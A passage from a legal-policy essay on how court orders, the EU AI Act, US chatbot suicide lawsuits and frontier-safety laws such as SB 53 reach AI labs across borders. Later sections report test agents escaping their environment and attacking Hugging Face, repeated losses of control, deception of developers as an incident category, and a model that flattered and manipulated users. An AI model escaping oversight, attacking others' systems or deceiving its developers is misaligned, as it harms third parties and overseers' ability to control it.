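On the day of the Amsterdam judgment, the European Parliament voted 569 to 45 for an EU-wide ban on AI services that undress people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *Court bans Grok from publishing deepfake nudes without consent* (2026). The Council had also proposed adding such a ban to the AI Act. The ban applies from 2 December 2026.

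The AI Act's ban is a much greater risk to a lab than the Dutch order. A company that violates it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the ban applies to every provider, including those that no victims' group has sued.

It is less clear whether a lab can comply with the ban by using a geoblock. The AI Act's bans apply to selling a system, putting it into service or using it in the EU, which suggests that blocking European users would be enough. But the Act also covers foreign providers if somebody uses their system's output in the EU. Suppose a man in Dallas uses an AI system to undress a woman from Lyon in a photograph. If he keeps the picture to himself, the ban probably does not apply. If he sends it to her colleagues in Lyon, they may be using the output in the EU, which the lab's block on European users would not have prevented. No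 court has decided this yet.

### Where a geoblock is enough

Geofencing usually works when a law protects the user, because a lab can see roughly where its users are. OpenAI could limit its age checks to Italy because the Garante wanted to protect children who used ChatGPT there. Geofencing fails when the law protects a third person who may be anywhere, as in the Amsterdam case. The same problem arises when an AI agent in Boston reads an email from someone in Dublin.

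Copyright looks like an exception. A songwriter is also a third person, yet a lab can often satisfy a German copyright ruling by blocking Germany, because German copyright covers only what happens in Germany. The Amsterdam prohibition on undressing instead depends on who is depicted. To predict whether a regional block will satisfy a rule, it therefore helps to ask which fact triggers the duty and whether the lab can observe it.

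Minnesota's law is meant to protect people in photographs, but it regulates the companies that offer the tool, and xAI responded by changing Grok for users in the state. Someone in Wisconsin could still try to use Grok to undress a Minnesotan in a photograph. The state argues that the harm occurs as soon as the software makes the image, before anyone shares it. On that view, images made in other states could still harm Minnesotans despite xAI's block.

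A duty based on where the victim lives closes that gap, but it makes a regional version almost impossible to build. The lab then compares its loss from dropping the function everywhere (L in the algebra) with the penalty for keeping it. xAI says it already forbids users to undress real people, so L should be small. But it sued Minnesota over images it wants to keep allowing, which suggests that L is larger than its rules imply.

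## Lawsuits over harm to users and over catastrophic risk

American families have sued AI companies over suicides and other harm to people who confided in chatbots. A lab can usually tell which country a user is in, so it could limit new safeguards to Americans, but OpenAI has offered most of its safeguards for teenagers worldwide. In November 2026 two suits in California went further and asked judges to control how labs build and test their models. Labs start testing a model before it has users, so changes to that testing would be harder to limit to Americans.

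### The Garcia and Raine cases

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, along with its two founders and Google. Google had licensed the company's technology and hired the founders. The companies argued that the chatbot's words were speech protected by the First Amendment.

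In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Orlando, declined to accept that argument at such an early stage and let most of the claims continue, including product liability. If a chatbot is a product, a family can win by showing that a defective design caused the harm, without proving that the company was careless. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so no jury heard the case and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

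Character.AI is now bankrupt. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, mentions both the lawsuits over children's deaths and serious revenue problems, so the suits may not have been the main cause. American law normally pauses suits against a bankrupt company, and families with unsettled claims must then compete with its other creditors.

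Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 26 August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam over several months and that OpenAI hurried the model he used, GPT-4o, to market. OpenAI denies responsibility. In its November 2025 answer, it said Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Much of the case therefore depends on whether a safer design would probably have prevented his death.

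The Raines want damages and an injunction that would require age verification, parental consent, alerts to parents, and an automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm. OpenAI could make all of these changes for California alone. But the Raines also want OpenAI to delete models and training data built from minors' conversations without proper safeguards, and deleting a model would remove it for users everywhere. No verdict or settlement has been publicly reported.

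### More families, and nine states

Seven more suits followed in California in November 2025, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). They allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it flattered and manipulated people. Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the groups behind them, announced three further suits in October 2026, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. California's courts are handling many of these cases together. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports a similar claim against Google, in which a North Carolina couple allege that Gemini coached their 13-year-old daughter to plan her suicide when she used it on a school laptop.

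State governments rely on different law. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, the first such suit by a state according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). On 14 October, eight more states filed separate but largely identical complaints, which Bernard and Hendrix analyse in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states' main charge is that OpenAI told parents and other users that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

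A state can win a case about misleading claims without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which makes these suits easier in one respect than the Raines'. But OpenAI could respond to a deception claim by changing what it says about the product without changing the product.

Each state's power is also limited to its own territory. The Florida Attorney General asks the court to stop the practices "in the State of Florida". If all nine states won similar orders, OpenAI would have to run a different version of ChatGPT in each state, withdraw from those states, or make one change for the whole country. A single American version would probably be the cheapest, but the orders would not require OpenAI to make the same change in France.

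### What the companies changed

The companies' own announcements give the following dates and places.

| Announced | Change | Where at launch | Separate European date |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI: stricter filters for minors and a reminder after an hour's use | No country limit announced | None, though the minimum age was already 16 in the EU and 13 elsewhere |
| August 2025 | ChatGPT: reminders to take a break | No country limit announced | None |
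| September 2025 | ChatGPT: parental controls | All users | None |
| October 2025 | ChatGPT: default model retrained to respond better to distress | All users | None |
| October 2025 | Meta: parents' control over teenagers' chats with AI characters, planned for early 2026 | US, UK, Canada and Australia | None given for the EU |
| October 2025 | Character.AI: no open-ended chat for under-18s from late November | No country limit announced | None |
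| January 2026 | ChatGPT: age prediction | Consumer accounts outside the EU | "In the coming weeks" |
| January 2026 | Meta: teenagers lose access to AI characters until a new version is ready | Worldwide | None |

To use ChatGPT's parental controls, a parent and a teenager aged 13 to 17 link their accounts, and either can invite the other. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, switch off features such as voice and image generation, and keep the teenager's chats out of training. OpenAI may alert the parent if its reviewers see signs of acute distress. The teenager can unlink the account, but the parent gets a notice. These are ordinary account features, so OpenAI could easily have limited them to one country.

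The change to how ChatGPT handles distress is different because OpenAI made it by training the model. Keeping the old behaviour for some countries would have meant running an older model there, with no obvious benefit to anyone. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the change and says that, in its own tests, the new version gave 65–80% fewer unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which comes to 1.2 million people a week out of 800 million.

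Age prediction estimates whether an account belongs to a minor from signals such as the account's age, the times of day it is used and the age the user gave. OpenAI's system applies the teenage settings when its estimate is uncertain, and an adult can undo them by sending a selfie to a verification company. Even a low error rate can restrict many adults. If 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to teenagers, and the system catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of adults, it flags 90 teenagers and 45 adults. A third of the restricted accounts then belong to adults.

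OpenAI attributed the later European date to regional requirements, which it did not name. The GDPR regulates profiling, which includes predicting things about a person from their behaviour. Europe's strict data rules therefore probably delayed a protection for European children.

### Is American liability setting the worldwide standard?

The timing suggests that it may be. OpenAI promised parental controls on the day the Raines sued and released them to everyone 34 days later. By contrast, when Italy demanded age verification in 2023, OpenAI introduced it only there.

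The difference exists partly because people from other countries can sue a lab in the US state where it has its headquarters. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI in California over her daughter's suicide (according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*). In October the parents of a Chinese national with epilepsy also sued there, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

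A safeguard for Americans alone would not protect OpenAI from these claims. Suppose that families abroad bring 20 such cases in California and that each costs OpenAI an expected $5 million. An American-only safeguard would leave that $100 million of liability in place, and extending existing account software to other countries would almost certainly cost less. This estimate is uncertain because a California judge may send a foreign family's case to the courts of their own country if those are clearly better placed to hear it.

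But several other pressures arrived at almost the same time as the Raines' suit:

- **Press coverage.** *The New York Times* published the family's account on the day they sued, so OpenAI's promise that day could have been a response to either.
- **Earlier product problems.** OpenAI had withdrawn an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, and it added the break reminders three weeks before the suit.
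- **Officials.** The day before the suit, 44 attorneys general warned AI companies about harm to children. The Federal Trade Commission demanded information from seven companies in September.
- **State laws.** New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California signed one in October that applied from January 2026. Both require a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide.

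The state laws explain the work on distress better than they explain the other changes, since neither law requires parental controls or age prediction. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had unusual influence over OpenAI because his office was reviewing its plan to restructure. In September 2025 he said he was "encouraged" by Altman's response to his concerns about children, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Campaigners were also preparing a children's safety initiative, which was expected to reach the November 2026 ballot, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

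American pressure as a whole convincingly explains the changes, and the lawsuits were probably an important part of it. But tort law has not set a standard, since no judge or jury has decided which safeguards a careful chatbot company must provide. OpenAI chose its own safeguards, and they fall short of what the Raines demand because ChatGPT does not verify every user's age or require a parent's consent.

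### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026, too late to explain the changes made in 2025. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to minors and to users' mental well-being. OpenAI knew much earlier that designation was possible, but duties that do not yet apply are a weak explanation for features it released a year before the designation.

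ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, above the 45 million threshold for designation under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that ChatGPT does not search the web in many conversations. A teenager who confides in ChatGPT may therefore be using a part of the service that the designation does not clearly cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function may still count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess.

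The Commission can order changes only to the service in the EU, so the designation could affect users elsewhere mainly through information. OpenAI will have to undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. If an audit found that ChatGPT handles distressed teenagers badly, American families could use any published findings in court, and OpenAI would find it hard to defend fixing the problem only in Europe.

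### Why a safety framework covers the whole model

Labs also publish plans for much rarer and larger harms, such as a cyberattack on a power grid, an engineered pathogen, or a model that escapes its developer's control. OpenAI's plan is the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. These safety frameworks work in roughly the same way. The lab tests a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and compares the results with thresholds it set in advance. If the model crosses one, the lab adds protections before releasing it, and in some cases before using it internally.

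Such a plan is hard to vary by country because labs test the weights, which are the same for users everywhere. Once a lab has tested a model for the EU, it can apply the same test worldwide at no extra cost. Protection against theft is also hard to vary by country, since someone who steals the weights from a server in Virginia can run them anywhere. If a lab relaxed its biology filters only in countries with no law on the subject, someone in Paris could reach the weaker version through a VPN, and a pathogen made in one country could spread worldwide.

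Labs can vary some safeguards between users. For example, a filter that refuses advanced questions about viruses annoys legitimate biologists, and a lab could loosen it for some users. But labs have mostly made these distinctions by customer rather than by country, as Anthropic did when it reserved Mythos 5 for selected organisations.

### Three sets of rules

The EU's Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act now require or recommend such a plan. The Code's safety and security chapter covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The two state laws apply to frontier developers.

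| | Code's safety chapter | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with the AI Act | Binding since January 2026 | Binding from January 2027 |
| Models covered | Those with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Above 10²⁶ training operations | Above 10²⁶ training operations |
| Main duty | Write a framework, follow it and give it to the AI Office | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it |
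| Outside testing | Expected, with exceptions | Disclose whether it took place | Disclose whether it took place |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | Set by the AI Act: 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

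The heaviest duties in both state laws apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 53 also requires large developers to send California regular assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The law protects whistleblowers, who can sue but can win only injunctions and legal fees (Regulatory Oversight, 2025).

The EU's rules are the most demanding. They cover models trained with a tenth of the computation that California's SB 53 requires, allow fines that could reach billions for a large lab, and let the Commission order a company to withdraw a model. New York nearly adopted a similar power. In 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with the governor removed the ban and moved the law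 closer to SB 53.

These rules are largely nested in Frankenreiter's sense. A lab that sends the authorities a first report within 24 hours of any serious incident would meet every deadline in the table, and one set of tests can support all three frameworks. But the frameworks define an incident differently. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that shows a much higher catastrophic risk.

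That gap mattered in July 2026, when models OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the attack triggered none of California's disclosure rules and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. It proposed defining a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

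### One framework or several

Each lab appears to have one set of tests and thresholds, with extra documents for particular laws. Anthropic, for example, published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Both documents concern the same models, and neither gives users outside California weaker protections.

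OpenAI has also tried to reduce the paperwork. In an August 2025 letter, it asked California to treat labs as compliant if they had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency (OpenAI, 2025). This is close to Bradford's prediction that firms that follow EU rules will want the same rules at home, although OpenAI wanted credit for work it was already doing, not a stricter law. California did not accept the code as a substitute. SB 53 lets the state recognise equivalent federal standards on reporting incidents, but not European ones.

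It is harder to show that Europe caused the labs to adopt their frameworks. Anthropic published its first in September 2023 and OpenAI followed that December, well before the AI Act took effect. The wide support for the safety chapter suggests that following it is little burden for labs. Even xAI signed it, while refusing the copyright chapter.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress and promised to give outside evaluators desks and access inside the company. Constantin (2026) objects in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that much of this has been EU law since August 2025 and that Amodei never mentions Europe. The objection is partly right. Article 55 of the AI Act already requires adversarial testing, security and incident reports, but it does not require labs to slow down or to give outside evaluators desks.

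A lab's published framework can also be used against it, because SB 53 makes the lab's promises enforceable. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of not following its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "high" cybersecurity risk rating. OpenAI said it had complied. A lab can protect itself from such complaints by promising less, so making frameworks binding may also make them vaguer.

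### California v OpenAI

As of 5 December 2026, no court has ordered a lab to adopt a rule about catastrophic risk. Such rules have so far come from statutes and voluntary codes, and labs' own accidents have prompted further changes. Plaintiffs in two new cases are asking judges to intervene.

California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models it knew were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and ignored or missed signs that they had escaped. It says that hundreds of agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity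 failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 cases.

The complaint relies on two old, general laws instead of SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta says OpenAI's assurances about secure testing were misleading. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares, and he argues that uncontrolled agents endanger anyone with a computer on the internet. California governments have used nuisance law against lead paint makers, but its use against software testing is new.

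Bonta wants orders that would stop the alleged practices and remove the danger, along with repayment, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. The two defendants would owe $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500) if the court counted 80 losses of control, or $5 billion if it counted a million misled users.

OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has found. Its spokesman said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). By 26 August, OpenAI had announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and extra monitoring. Bonta's office announced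 its investigation in September, so the attack and the publicity explain those changes better than the lawsuit does.

OpenAI could not easily limit a court's testing rule to California. If it moved the tests to Texas, an agent that escaped there could still attack a hospital in Sacramento. The duty would depend on where the victims are, as in the Dutch order against Grok, and OpenAI cannot know in advance where they would be. An order would also bind the company wherever it ran the tests.

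### The suit to halt frontier development

Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits asked the same court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new AI models. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the complaint cites cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that their technology could someday destroy humanity.

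The groups also rely on the Unfair Competition Law. The practices they call unlawful include letting AI systems improve themselves and developing artificial general intelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a blog report. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled. No ruling has been reported since.

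Private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. The groups say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the groups may well meet this requirement. Their request is a bigger obstacle. California judges may decline to apply the law when a case would require them to make complex economic policy, and deciding whether five companies may build new models seems to require that. The companies' warnings show that they know of the risk, but not that building a model is illegal.

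If a judge granted the halt, it would have a greater effect abroad than any order so far, because these companies supply many of the most capable models in Europe and Asia, and users there would get no new ones from them. But the order would bind only the defendants. Mistral in Paris and Moonshot in Beijing could continue, and their models would still be available in California unless someone sued them too.
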